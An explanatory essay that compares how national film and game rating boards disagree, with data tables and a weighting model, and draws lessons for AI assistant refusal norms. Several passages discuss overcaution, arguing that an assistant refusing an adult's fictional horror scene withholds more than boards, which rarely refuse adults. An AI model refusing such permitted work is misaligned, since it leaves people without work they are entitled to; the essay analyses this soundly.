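# What disagreement among national content rating boards implies for AI refusal norms

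## How rating boards and AI assistants decide what people may see

A content rating is a label on a film, game or other work that shows which ages it suits and, often, what is in it. Rating boards assign these labels for a country or region. Governments run some boards and the entertainment industry runs others, but they all judge much the same topics: sex, violence, drugs, strong language, horror, self-harm and discrimination. Boards in different countries often give the same work different ratings, and what a board allows changes over the years.

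AI assistants such as ChatGPT deal with the same topics as rating boards when people ask them for sex scenes, jokes full of swearing, or a frank account of what a drug feels like. An assistant answers some of these requests and declines others. The rule that determines which ones it declines is a refusal norm, whether a company wrote it down or the model learned it in training. The same assistant usually serves people in many countries, so companies face the question of what could justify one set of refusal norms for everyone when boards with published criteria and decades of practice can't agree on what people should see. But a rating and a refusal often have different effects on the person who wants the material, and in those cases the comparison doesn't work.

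### One film through a board

Australia's handling of *Gladiator II* shows the usual steps, which the Classification Board (2025), the country's statutory rating body, describes in its 2024–25 annual report. A distributor applies in writing and pays a fee. The Board then has 20 days to decide, or five for a priority application, though it tries to rate cinema films within three. Members watch the film and take notes by hand. By law they must weigh the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, any artistic or educational merit, the general character of the work and its likely audience.

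Published guidelines divide content into six elements (themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity), and members grade the impact of each from very mild to high. The strongest element in effect sets the category. *Anora*, with more than 434 uses of strong coarse language in 139 minutes, would have reached MA 15+ on its language alone. Context can also lower a rating, as when comic treatment helped keep the science-fiction film *Mickey 17* at the milder M.

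On 21 November 2024 the Board classified *Gladiator II* MA 15+, which admits under-15s only with a parent or guardian, and added the advice "Strong themes and violence". The distributor, Paramount Pictures, asked for a review. Reviews go to a separate body that makes a fresh decision under the same rules, as the Classification Review Board's *Gladiator II classified MA 15+* explains. Three members met on 2 December. According to the Classification Review Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2024), they unanimously chose MA 15+ again but changed the advice to "Strong violence and injury detail". A review can also change the category. The Classification Review Board's *Sissy classified MA 15+* reports that the horror film moved down from R 18+, which only adults may see, to MA 15+.

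British practice is similar, but it shows more clearly how distributors influence the result. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) accepts only the full and final edit. Rating an average-length film costs about £800, according to the BBFC's *How we rate films*. At least two Compliance Officers usually watch the film and recommend a rating for a manager to approve. Doubtful cases can go up to the chief executive and president, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The BBFC publishes records of those senior discussions in its *Statutory Classifiers Minutes*.

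Companies often send in early cuts or scripts to find out what rating to expect, the trade publication Screen Daily reported. They also cut finished films to get a lower rating. The distributor of the Indian mystery *Aghathiyaa* wanted a 12A, which admits under-12s with an adult, but the BBFC would have given the uncut film a 15. The distributor removed some strong violence and got the 12A in February 2025, according to a BBFC note in *Original Version*, a catalogue of cut films on the campaign site Melon Farmers.

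The BBFC's *What we do* says that cuts to films in Britain are usually the company's own choice, made to get a lower category. The Independent Cinema Office's *Useful exhibitor resources* distinguishes these voluntary cuts from compulsory ones, which the BBFC requires when it could not otherwise pass the film under the law or its own guidelines.

### Who runs the boards

In the United States, the film industry rates its own films. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, has run a voluntary scheme with the support of cinema owners since 1968, according to Terra Media's 2009 reference list, *Film classification schemes*. Video games have a similar scheme, which shows that voluntary ratings can be well enforced. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and every console maker now requires its ratings. Shops turn away 87% of under-17s who try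 to buy a game rated M, for Mature, according to a Federal Trade Commission figure cited on the ESRB's *Ratings* page.

The BBFC is an independent, non-governmental body whose legal authority comes from public authorities. Local councils license cinemas and the BBFC rates films on their behalf, so a council can permit a film that has no BBFC rating. A 1984 statute made BBFC classification mandatory for physical videos, such as discs.

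State bodies rate films in Australia and France. The Australian Classification Board applies a code agreed by federal, state and territory ministers. In France, a commission of the CNC, the national film agency, administers a statutory scheme. Both rated the horror film *Terrifier 3* adults-only, and the Australian board notes that it was the first horror film to receive France's 18 rating since *Saw 3* in 2006.

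Too many downloadable games are released for any panel to play them all, so several boards founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013. A developer fills in a questionnaire about the game's content, and software turns the answers into a rating for each participating region. The tool issued 394,619 Australian ratings in 2024–25, while the Board rated 119 games. The Board and its delegates checked about 4,600 of the tool's ratings and replaced 83% of those they checked. That figure overstates the tool's error rate because the checkers sought out risky material, such as gore and simulated gambling, and 43% of the replacements changed only the content advice.

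Streaming companies in Australia now rate most of their own catalogues too, using approved software or trained staff. Human panels still rate the big releases. The Classification Board (2026) rated more than 80% of the 20 top-earning films at the Australian box office in 2025.

### Advice, age limits and refusals

A rating board's decision can have three different effects, whoever runs the board. It may only advise, as Australia's M rating does. An M means the Board does not recommend the film for under-15s, but a ten-year-old can lawfully buy a ticket. The decision may instead set an enforceable age limit, as Australia's R 18+ does. Or the board may give the work no rating at all, which Australia calls "refused classification".

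The number on a label doesn't reliably indicate which of these applies. Australia's M and Britain's 15 both concern people under 15, but only the British rating bars them. The American R admits under-17s accompanied by an adult. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *International comparison of film classifications* therefore sorts categories by who may watch: anyone, only people of the stated age, or anyone with a parent or guardian. The age set for adult categories also varies, and Singapore's top category starts at 21.

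Unlike age ratings, refused classification also restricts adults. Nobody may legally sell, hire out, advertise or exhibit a refused film in Australia. This is in tension with the first principle of the country's classification code, that "adults should be able to read, hear, see and play what they want". The code's exceptions include offensive depictions of children and treatments of sex, drugs or cruelty that go beyond what reasonable adults generally accept. Britain has a similar limit. The BBFC's *1 in 3 adult pornography users exposed to violent or abusive content* gives the example of pornography that depicts non-consensual activity, which the BBFC would refuse to classify, making it illegal to supply on disc.

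People who apply the same Australian rules can still disagree about where that limit falls. In December 2025 X Corp, which runs the social network X, challenged the refusal of a short video clip. The Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board’s decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28”)* (2025) records that a majority of the panel moved the clip to R 18+, while a minority would have kept it from adults as well. X Corp challenged another refusal in May 2026 and lost two to one, according to the Board's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2026).

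### One request through an assistant

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to write a horror scene in which a killer clown skins a man's face, like the scene in *Terrifier 3* that lasts about three minutes. Up to three parties influence the reply: the provider, which is the company that trained the model; the deployer, a business or person that has built a product on it; and the user, who typed the request.

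OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company ranked its models' instructions as of March 2026. Hard rules that neither deployers nor users can override rank highest. OpenAI reserves most of these for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of law, and gives the example of a request for help making a bomb. A fictional murder with no usable instructions would presumably not break these rules.

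The deployer's settings come next. The deployer of a homework app for ten-year-olds might tell the model to leave out all gore, while the deployer of a writing tool for horror novelists might ask for as much detail as the author wants. Users can adjust the model's behaviour within those settings. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a roast, meaning comic insults, and the model should generally oblige even though its default is to avoid abuse. A default applies only when neither the deployer nor the user has asked for something else.

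The model may then answer the clown request with a full scene, a partial one that cuts away before the knife comes out, or a refusal. The layers describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but it acknowledges that the models do not fully match the document. Training can instil behaviour nobody intended, so a refusal may come from a written rule or from a side effect of training. This order of precedence is separate from what companies write about gore, sex or drugs.

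### What a refusal corresponds to

A board's "18" still lets adults see a film, so it differs from an assistant's refusal even though both mark the strong end of the scale. Equating the two is the main mistake in this comparison. Australian adults could buy a ticket to *Terrifier 3*, but if the assistant declines to write the clown scene, an adult novelist gets no more than a child would.

An age limit most closely resembles AI rules that treat minors differently, such as the extra safeguards OpenAI applies to users under 18. Advice to parents resembles a warning attached to a full answer. Refused classification resembles a refusal to an adult, and a compulsory cut resembles a partial answer. A voluntary cut looks more like a deployer's choice of tame settings for a family product. The distributor of *Aghathiyaa*, for example, chose to cut the film when it could have released it uncut with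 a 15.

It follows that when two boards split between 12 and 15, or between 15 and 18, they are disagreeing about children. Their split is evidence about how an assistant should treat young users, and says little about what it should withhold from adults. For that, the decisions that count are refusals and compulsory cuts, and refusals at least are rare. The Australian figures for 2024–25, grouped by effect, are these:

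| Works rated | Advice only (G, PG, M) | Age limit (MA 15+, R 18+) | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema films | 268 | 128 | 0 |
| Films for sale or hire | 200 | 33 | 3 |
| Games rated by the Board | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| Games rated by the IARC tool | 380,356 | 13,658 | 605 |

The IARC refusals come to about one game in 650. The report's count of three refused films is hard to reconcile with the Classification Board's statement, in the same report, that it refused no commercial film that year, but the share refused is tiny either way.

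In Britain, the BBFC rated a record 1,315 films for cinemas in 2025 and gave 4% of them an 18. This shows only that adults-only ratings are uncommon. The 4% is not a refusal rate, since adults could see the films rated 18, and the BBFC's announcement of its annual report does not include a count of refusals.

Boards refuse few works partly because distributors know the rules, ask about ratings in advance and have little reason to pay for a refusal, so low counts don't prove that boards would tolerate nearly anything. The refusal rate also depends on which works are submitted. In Australia, most books and magazines need no rating, and the law requires one only for those likely to be refused or restricted. The Board rated 12 publications on ordinary applications in 2024–25 and refused six. People don't screen their requests to an assistant in this way, so a board's refusal rate can't serve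 as a target for an assistant's. The counts do show that boards very seldom deny adults a work that its makers thought fit to release.

This comparison excludes help with weapons. Although Australia's code refuses works that "promote, incite or instruct in matters of crime or violence", nearly all of a board's work consists of judging how a depiction will affect the people who see it and whether they are old enough for it. Working instructions for a bomb endanger people who never read them, whether or not the reader is an adult. If a French panel is more relaxed about screen violence than an Australian one, that is a reason to reconsider refusals of horror stories but not of bomb instructions.

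## How far boards disagree about the same works

Researchers measure disagreement between two countries' boards by converting their ratings to numbers and comparing the averages for works that both have rated. Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, did this for mainstream films, most of them from Hollywood studios, released in cinemas in nine countries between 1996 and 2000. They scored each rating as the youngest age at which the board recommended seeing the film without a parent, so a German 12 counted as 12, an American R as 17, and a rating open to everyone as 0.

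They then paired the United States with each of the other countries and kept only the films that both had rated. The American average was higher in every pair:

| Compared with | Films | Mean age, US | Mean age, other country | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 156 | 13.94 | 13.07 | 0.9 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 13.91 | 12.81 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 136 | 13.87 | 10.76 | 3.1 |
| Sweden | 107 | 14.23 | 10.61 | 3.6 |
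| Hong Kong | 73 | 14.58 | 10.38 | 4.2 |
| Spain | 122 | 13.87 | 7.70 | 6.2 |
| Italy | 26 | 14.54 | 2.69 | 11.9 |
| France | 93 | 14.04 | 1.55 | 12.5 |

By this measure, the average film was rated suitable for 14-year-olds in the United States and for toddlers in France. The American average differs from the British and Australian averages by only about a year, and these differences may be due to chance. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level for Britain (p = 0.042) and falls just short for Australia (p = 0.056).

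Some of these pairs may be different versions of a film, because distributors cut films for particular markets, as the distributor of *Aghathiyaa* did in Britain. *Antecedents and Consequences of Third-Party Products Evaluation Systems* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, repeated the comparison using only films with the same running time in both countries. The French gap stayed above 12 years. The British gap stayed at about a year, but only 62 films were left and it was no longer statistically significant. Running time is a rough check, since an editor can swap one shot for another of the same length.

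Leenders and Eliashberg also report that 4% of films were open to all ages in the United States and 66% in France. The 66% doesn't fit the French average. No film in the sample had a French rating above 12, according to the 2006 version, so an average of 1.55 over 93 films means that 12 films got a 12 and the other 81, or 87%, were open to everyone. The 19% they give for Italy also looks like a mistake. Five films out of 26 with a limit of 14 produce exactly the Italian average, which makes 19% the share that Italy restricted. So France and Italy were probably even more lenient than the published percentages suggest.

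### When advice counts as an age limit

The American averages depend heavily on two categories that don't keep anyone out of a cinema, PG ("parental guidance suggested") and PG-13 ("parents strongly cautioned"). Leenders and Eliashberg scored them as ages 10 and 13. PG usually specifies no age, so they used 10, which boards had suggested in telephone interviews as a practical benchmark.

If PG and PG-13 counted as unrestricted instead, only R films would add to the American average, which would be 17 multiplied by the share of films rated R. Leenders and Eliashberg put more than half of American ratings at 14 or above, which in their coding can only mean R, so the new average would be above 8.5. If 4% of films scored 0 and all the others scored at least 10, the original average of 14.04 means that at most about 63% were rated R, because 0.63 × 17 + 0.33 × 10 is roughly 14. The recoded average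 would therefore be between 8.5 and 10.8, provided that those shares hold for the 93 films shown in both countries.

Children can still see an R-rated film with a parent, so the coding could be stricter and count only ratings that bar even accompanied children. NC-17 is the only such American rating, and no film in the sample has it, so the American average would be zero.

| What counts as a restriction | Mean age, US | Mean age, France | Gap in years |
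|---|---|---|---|
| Any recommended age, as published | 14.04 | 1.55 | 12.5 |
| Only ratings that stop a child going alone | 8.5 to 10.8 | 1.55 | 7 to 9 |
| Only ratings that stop a child going with a parent | 0 | 1.55 | −1.6 |

Depending on the coding, the same ratings of the same films can make the United States look far stricter than France or slightly more lenient. All three codings are defensible, but they measure different things. The published one measures the advice boards give parents, and the last one measures the decisions boards take away from parents.

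Australia's average has the same weakness. Leenders and Eliashberg scored the advisory M and the enforceable MA 15+ alike, as 15.

Enforcement can also change how restrictive a rating system is, even when the labels stay the same. Games in the United States and Ontario, Canada, carry identical ESRB labels. The New Zealand Classification Office's *Comparing classifications 2012 & 2013* (2014) scored the American system as the least restrictive for games because no law enforces it. Ontario enforces the labels, and the Office scored them there as stricter than New Zealand's own ratings.

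### Countries with few categories

That official New Zealand report compares the ratings of 260 films and 112 games. The Office scored each country's categories from mildest to strictest, giving lower scores to ratings that let a child in with a parent. It found that 75% of the films had a similar rating in the United Kingdom, but only 18% did in the United States. On average, Singapore and the United Kingdom were stricter than New Zealand on films, while the United States, Ontario and Australia were more lenient.

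The United States was the strictest of nine countries in Leenders and Eliashberg's data, but it is on the lenient side in New Zealand's study. This is partly because an R, which scored 17 points in Leenders and Eliashberg's study, counts as a weak restriction in New Zealand's, and partly because the American system has very few categories for this kind of film. The American board gave 87% of the films an R, while New Zealand can choose between R13, R15, R16 and R18, among others.

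A category as wide as the American R produces disagreement in both directions. The New Zealand Classification Office's *Comparing classifications 2010 & 2011* (2013) lists 18 films, including *Drive* and *Saw 3D*, that the United States rated R and New Zealand restricted to adults. Another 18 films were rated R in the United States but only M, an advisory rating, in New Zealand. By New Zealand's standards, the American board looks too lenient on the first group and too strict on the second, though it rated both R. The Office suspects that the American board is stricter about sex in the films New Zealand rated M, which would mean the shortage of categories isn't the whole explanation.

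A single rating category can greatly affect how often two boards agree. Until 2013 Australia had no adult rating for games, and only 14% of the games in the 2012 sample had ratings consistent with New Zealand's. Australia then introduced R 18+ for games, and the figure rose to 49% the next year. The two years cover different games, so the new category may not account for all of the rise, but a sudden change in either country's attitudes to games is an unlikely explanation.

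The 75% and 18% also come from an unusual set of films. The New Zealand Classification Office mostly sees material for mature audiences, because milder films get a local label based on their Australian rating, or on their British one if Australia hasn't rated them. The Office explains that this "cross-rating" applies only to unrestricted films. A sample of all films would show much more agreement with Australia, because New Zealand law requires cross-rating.

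### Twelve films in seven European countries

European boards are easier to compare because most of their categories are plain ages. The Slovenian rating site Gledoskop published ratings for 12 films from 2014, which it took from the German journal *TV Diskurs*. In this table, based on Gledoskop's *International comparison* (2016), "All" means open to all ages, and the averages count both "All" and the British PG as 0:

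| Film | France | Denmark | Sweden | Germany | UK | Austria | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maleficent* | All | 11 | 11 | 6 | PG | 10 | 12 |
| *A Million Ways to Die in the West* | All | 11 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| *Edge of Tomorrow* | All | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12A | 12 | 16 |
| *Transformers: Age of Extinction* | All | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12A | 12 | 12 |
| *The Purge: Anarchy* | 12 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
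| *Deliver Us From Evil* | 12 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| *Sin City 2* | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes* | All | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12A | 12 | 12 |
| *Sex Tape* | All | 7 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| *Dracula Untold* | All, with a warning | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| *Lucy* | All | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| *The Expendables 3* | All | 11 | 15 | 16 | 12A | 16 | 12 |
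| Mean age | 3.0 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

Six of the seven averages fall within two years of each other, and France's is about ten years lower. The sample of twelve films is very small and not random, but the pattern matches the older data.

France seems to agree with its neighbours about which films are strongest, but it draws its age lines in different places. It restricted only three of the 12 films, the same three that every other country rated 15 or above.

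Britain rated the sex comedy *Sex Tape* 15 and the action film *The Expendables 3* 12A. Germany rated them 12 and 16, and Sweden rated them 7 and 15. Moving the age lines up or down can't reconcile these ratings, because Britain put the films in the opposite order from Germany and Sweden. The boards must be weighting kinds of content differently.

A much larger and newer set of films gives similar results. *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, by the film analyst Stephen Follows, uses ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. Follows numbered each country's categories from mildest to strictest and calculated how closely the ratings tracked the amount of sex in each film, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Japan scored 0.59, the United States and Britain 0.44, France 0.28 and Sweden 0.16.

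These correlations don't measure how many years apart the boards' ratings are. A board can also score low because it rates nearly everything for all ages, which leaves little variation to correlate with other boards' ratings. This probably lowers the French figure, but it is a less likely explanation for Sweden, which used three different ratings for the 12 films above.

For streaming services, nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of this kind.

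### Games: similar order, different labels

Boards agree more about games than the film averages might suggest. *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe* (Dogruel and Joeckel, 2013) compared the ESRB's ratings of 186 games with those of PEGI, the scheme that most European countries use, and the USK, Germany's separate games board. Each game had been among the 50 best sellers in Europe or the Americas in 2008, 2009 or 2010.

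The three boards put the games in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.95 between the ESRB and PEGI, 0.87 between the ESRB and the USK, and 0.86 between PEGI and the USK. About half of the games were mild enough for each board's lowest commonly used category, and those are easy to agree on, so the correlations may be lower among games that are harder to judge.

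The boards also let children play a similar share of the games. At 13, a child could play 74% of them under the American ratings, 68% under the German and 67% under PEGI's. The largest gap from age six onwards is at 17, when the American ratings allow every game in the sample and the European ones still exclude more than a fifth. This gap is mostly a difference in labelling, since the American M rating starts at 17 and the top European categories start at 18.

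Dogruel and Joeckel also used surveys of 12- and 13-year-olds' favourite games to see how much the choice of board would matter to children. Among the German children who named any favourites, 25% had at least one that the USK rated above their age, compared with 16% under the ESRB's ratings. Among American children, the figure was 28% under the ESRB and would have been 34% under the USK, but that difference was not statistically significant. So for most of these children, using the other country's ratings would not have changed whether they had a favourite rated above their age.

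PEGI and the ESRB both label the content of games, and their labels agreed on intense violence but not on sex. All 32 games that the ESRB marked for intense violence also had PEGI's violence label. PEGI used its sex label on only five games, and the ESRB marked just one of those for sexual content. The two boards' sex labels were statistically unrelated.

Two games with the same age rating in the United States received the lowest and highest ratings in Germany. The American board, the ESRB, rated both *The Sims 2*, a game about running a household, and the war game *Call of Duty* Teen, for ages 13 and up. PEGI rated them 7 and 16, respectively. Germany's USK approved *The Sims 2* for all ages and restricted *Call of Duty* to adults.

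These figures are old, and both European boards have since started to consider how games make money when rating them. The USK added such criteria in 2023. Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* quotes the USK's managing director as saying that the criteria have applied to about 30% of the games submitted since, and that roughly a third of those got a higher rating as a result. PEGI's version took effect in June 2026. It sets a minimum rating of 16 for games that sell random items such as loot boxes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PEGI Updates EU Video Game Age-Rating System* (2026). A new comparison would have to separate disagreement about content from disagreement about sales methods.

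### Balatro

A single rule can produce a very large gap between ratings, as it did for *Balatro*, a card game in which players score points by making poker hands. The ESRB rated it suitable for ages 10 and up. ESRB's *Balatro*, the board's summary, mentions the poker theme but says the game "does not include making wagers". The ESRB evidently didn't regard the game as simulated gambling, which ESRB's *Ratings Guide* lists under Teen.

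PEGI first rated the game 3 and then raised it to 18, according to the Family Gaming Database. Under its criteria, games that taught players how to gamble automatically received an 18, and PEGI had applied those criteria strictly before. In a 2022 case on PEGI's list of appeals, the publisher of the text adventures *80 Days* and *Overboard!* argued that the context of the gambling should count. The appeal panel kept the 18 because the text essentially taught the rules of a casino game. A year earlier, in a case about violence, a panel had ruled that context "is not a factor" in a rating.

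*Balatro*'s publisher also appealed, this time successfully, and PEGI lowered the game's rating to 12 in February 2025 (Kerr, 2025). The panel accepted that the game explains poker hands but found that it "contained mitigating fantastical elements", according to PEGI's statement in GamesMarket's *Gambling Mechanics in Games*. Germany's USK had already given the game a 12 in April 2024.

The gap between PEGI and the ESRB thus fell from eight years to two without any change in the game. The eight-year gap was a poor measure of how differently Europeans and Americans feel about cards, especially as the game had already been rated 12 in Germany for ten months. PEGI promised finer criteria for gambling themes, but the law firm Reed Smith noted in 2026 that they didn't appear to have been published.

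*Balatro* also shows that one board's ratings of a game can vary more than two boards' ratings usually do. PEGI rated it 3, then 18, then 12. PEGI's appeals list has similar cases, including *Scrabble 2007*, which went from 12 to 3. Some ratings change because the board was missing information, as when *Stardew Valley* rose from 7 to 12 after a review found casino games that the publisher hadn't disclosed. Publishers usually appeal only when they think a rating is wrong, so these cases can't show how often boards make mistakes, but they are a good reason not to draw broad conclusions from any single title.

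### How much of the gap survives

The one-year gap between the United States and Britain is barely significant, and New Zealand's scoring reverses it. The evidence doesn't support any firm ranking of the English-speaking countries from strict to lenient.

France is lenient towards Hollywood films even when the comparison leaves out the United States, whose advisory ratings inflate its 12.5-year gap with France. Germany and Sweden state an age for each restricted category, and their averages in the 1996–2000 data are about nine years above France's. The gap for the 2014 films is about ten years. The German and Swedish comparisons don't use exactly the same films as the French one, but that difference is unlikely to account for nine years.

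Coding can't create the reversals over sex and violence either, because they appear within each board's own ranking. These reversals make a common standard harder to set than differences in cut-offs do. If boards differed only in their cut-offs, one scale with a different age line for each country would satisfy all of them.

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries and from films and games made to sell worldwide. Studios have strong reasons to make these works acceptable nearly everywhere, so boards could disagree more about local films. The results for Singapore, one of the few Asian countries in these comparisons, are consistent with that possibility. The New Zealand Office found that many films had ratings in Singapore that were far from its own, and that more films had been cut for a lower rating there than in any other country it compared.

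The measurements are weakest on refusals that apply to adults. A film that one board refuses has no rating from that board to compare, so it usually drops out of a matched sample, and the averages leave out the sharpest disagreements. Dogruel and Joeckel did record refusals. The USK had denied a rating to two of the best-selling games, *Army of Two* and *Gears of War 2*, both of which the ESRB and PEGI had rated. However, a German refusal only kept a game out of shops open to minors, and adults could still own it.

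## Why boards disagree

Two boards can disagree because they draw their age lines in different places or because they care about different things. A simple model separates these explanations. Suppose every film contains some measurable amount of violence, sex, strong language and so on. A board multiplies each amount by a weight, which expresses how much that kind of content matters to the board, and adds up the results:

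score = (weight on violence × amount of violence) + (weight on sex × amount of sex) + …

The board then compares the score with a series of cut-offs. A film that scores below the lowest cut-off is open to everyone, and each cut-off it reaches moves it up a category. Two boards have a cut-off difference if they use the same weights but different cut-offs, and a weighting difference if their weights differ.

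No board calculates this sum, but the model is still useful because boards that differ only in their cut-offs cannot produce certain patterns of ratings, whatever the numbers are.

### Two films in opposite orders

Boards that differ only in their cut-offs can never put two films in opposite orders. The proof takes four steps:

1. Boards with the same weights give any film the same score.
2. Take two films, A and B, where A scores at least as high as B. By step 1, this is true at both boards.
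3. A therefore reaches every cut-off that B reaches, wherever a board has placed its cut-offs.
4. So A's category is at least as high as B's at both boards. One board may put the films in the same category while the other puts A higher, but neither can put B higher.

The proof also works without addition. In Australia, the strongest element in effect sets the category. Two boards that both worked this way would still give each film the same score, and the rest of the proof would follow.

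Real boards do reverse the order of films. Leenders and Eliashberg give the example of the monster film *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding*:

| Film | Australia | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Godzilla* | PG (scored as 10) | 11 | PG-13 (13) |
| *My Best Friend's Wedding* | M (scored as 15) | All ages | PG-13 (13) |

The reversal doesn't depend on how the researchers converted ratings to ages, because M ranks above PG in Australia's own list of categories.

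Australia and Sweden therefore can't have been using the same scores with different cut-offs. Different weights would explain the result. As an invented example, suppose *Godzilla* has four units of violence and one of sex and strong language, while the comedy has no violence and three units of sex and strong language. *Godzilla* then scores higher if a board gives a unit of violence more than half the weight of a unit of sex and language, as Sweden would, and the comedy scores higher if the board gives it less than half, as Australia would.

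The other possible explanation is inconsistent judgement. Different people watch different films, and some rating bodies admit that this affects their ratings. In *Survey ICC2017* (2017), a questionnaire answered by 27 rating bodies, regulators and broadcasters, the German film board FSK listed as a disadvantage that its ratings depend on who sits on each panel. JIM, a Swiss youth protection body, said it was a problem that its ratings of sexual content depend on each expert's opinion. Australia's Classification Board wrote that some male classifiers occasionally miss threats of sexual violence and rate the material too low, though a later check generally catches this.

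Some reversals look like inconsistency. Sweden rated *The Danish Girl* 11 and the animated drama *Anomalisa* 7, while Denmark rated *The Danish Girl* 11 and *Anomalisa* 15. The two countries usually treat sex and violence very similarly, so differences in how they weigh such content don't obviously explain the reversal.

Either way, no single scale of strictness can reproduce every board's ratings. Such a scale would give each film one severity score and each board one strictness score, so no board could rate a more severe film lower than a milder one. The *Godzilla* pair breaks that rule. Neither of the two countries can be called stricter in general, since Australia was stricter about the comedy and, by the researchers' scoring, slightly more lenient about the monster film.

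If boards disagreed only because they were inconsistent, a single scale would still be right on average across many films because the errors would cancel out. If they used different weights, the scale would be repeatedly wrong in the same direction. Counting reversals is a poor way to detect this because broad rating categories hide them. For instance, the American board gave both films a PG-13, so its ratings don't show which one it thought stronger.

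### What boards give weight to

Price, Palsson and Gentile (2014) directly estimated how much weight sex, violence and profanity each carried when a country gave a film a mature rating. They used more than 1,000 films for which one of two companies, Screen It or Kids in Mind, had measured all three kinds of content. Among English-speaking countries, the United States placed the most weight on profanity and the least on violence. Across all countries, the United States and the Asian countries placed the most weight on sex, while the Scandinavian countries placed the least weight on sex and the most on violence.

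Price and colleagues find the American approach puzzling because, of the three, violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children. The approach makes more sense if the American board isn't trying to measure harm. Its members are parents, and its main purpose is to tell other parents what is in a film. Parents can object to swearing without believing that it harms anyone.

Follows, in *Which countries care most about violence in movies*, took the same films and countries as in the analysis of sex and calculated how closely ratings tracked violence. Six countries for which both figures are available show how much the balance varies:

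| Country | Correlation with violence | Correlation with sex | Violence ÷ sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| Norway | 0.74 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

The correlation between violence and a board's ratings doesn't measure how lenient the board is. If Norway moved every film up two categories, it would become much stricter, but its correlation would still be 0.74. A board that gave violent films an 18 and all others a 15 would have the same correlation as one that gave the same violent films a 12 and opened the rest to everyone. An earlier version of the article by Follows took the low figures for Singapore, Italy and the United Arab Emirates as a sign of "more lenient standards". The current version says that their ratings follow violence less closely,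 which is all the figures show. Singapore has a low correlation but was stricter on average than New Zealand in the New Zealand Classification Office's comparison.

A board's ratings can correlate weakly with violence because the board gives sexual content a heavy weight. If a board starts to rate sexual content more strictly, more of the variation in its ratings comes from sex, and the correlation with violence falls even though the board treats violence the same way.

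The last column of the table partly solves this problem. If sex and violence varied independently across films, each correlation in the model would equal the board's weight on that kind of content, measured per typical variation between films, divided by the spread of the board's scores. Dividing one correlation by the other cancels the spread and leaves the ratio of the weights. Inconsistent judgement and a shortage of categories weaken both correlations, so their effects would also roughly cancel. On this reading, Sweden gives violence about four times the weight of sex, and Singapore gives sex more weight than violence. These ratios are only rough, because sex and violence probably don't vary independently.

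Both studies find that Scandinavian boards react strongly to violence and weakly to sex, and that several Asian boards react strongly to sex. The studies agree less about the United States. The correlation between its ratings and sexual content is 0.44, the same as in Britain and Colombia and lower than in Ireland (0.53) and Mexico (0.51). The studies' methods may explain the difference, since Price and colleagues studied only what earns a film a mature rating, while Follows used the whole range of ratings. Both studies also apply one set of content measurements to every country, so they can't detect when a scene seems violent in Oslo but harmless in Tokyo.

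Given this evidence, different weights explain the *Godzilla* reversal better than inconsistent judgement does. Sweden rated the monster film more restrictively than the romantic comedy, and *The Expendables 3* more restrictively than *Sex Tape*, which fits a board that gives much more weight to violence than to sex. Two pairs prove little, but the same tendency appears across thousands of films, where inconsistent judgement should mostly average out.

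### Do experts make boards more lenient?

Weights explain why boards put films in different orders. Leenders and Eliashberg tried to explain why some boards give higher ratings overall. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how many years each factor adds to a film's rating when the other factors stay the same. Their samples from the nine countries add up to 1,076 ratings. The main estimates were these:

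| Factor | Estimated effect in years |
|---|---|
| Violence | +3.03 |
| Gore | +2.58 |
| Sex | +1.67 |
| Strong language | +0.83 (not significant) |
| Sensuality | −1.75 |
| Each extra board member | +0.21 |
| Industry representation | +0.38 (not significant) |
| Experts on the board | −8.31 |

The content factors are yes-or-no labels from the American board's descriptions. The first row shows that films the board flagged for violence got ratings about three years higher, averaged over all nine countries.

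That average doesn't show how the weights differ between countries. In this formula, countries can differ only by a number of years that is the same for every film. If it predicts a higher rating for *Godzilla* than for *My Best Friend's Wedding* in Sweden, it must predict the same order in Australia. The regression therefore can't reproduce the reversal that Leenders and Eliashberg use as an example.

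In the 2006 version of the study, Leenders and Eliashberg did test whether the weight on violence varied with a country's "masculinity", an index by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede of how far a culture prizes toughness and success over care for others. Violence raised ratings less in countries with higher scores. The estimate implies a difference of about one year between Spain, which had the lowest score in that sample, and Italy, which had the highest. The effect was clear under one statistical method and borderline under the other. That version did not include Sweden, which would have made the test much stronger because it scores 5 on the index, compared with Italy's 70.

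The most striking estimate, taken literally, means that putting experts in paediatrics, psychology or sociology on a board lowers its ratings by about eight years. Leenders and Eliashberg had expected an effect in this direction. They argue that lay people, especially parents, tend to imagine the worst case, and compare them to jurors, who tend to punish more harshly than professional judges. They also suggest that governments could make ratings stricter or more lenient by changing who sits on the board.

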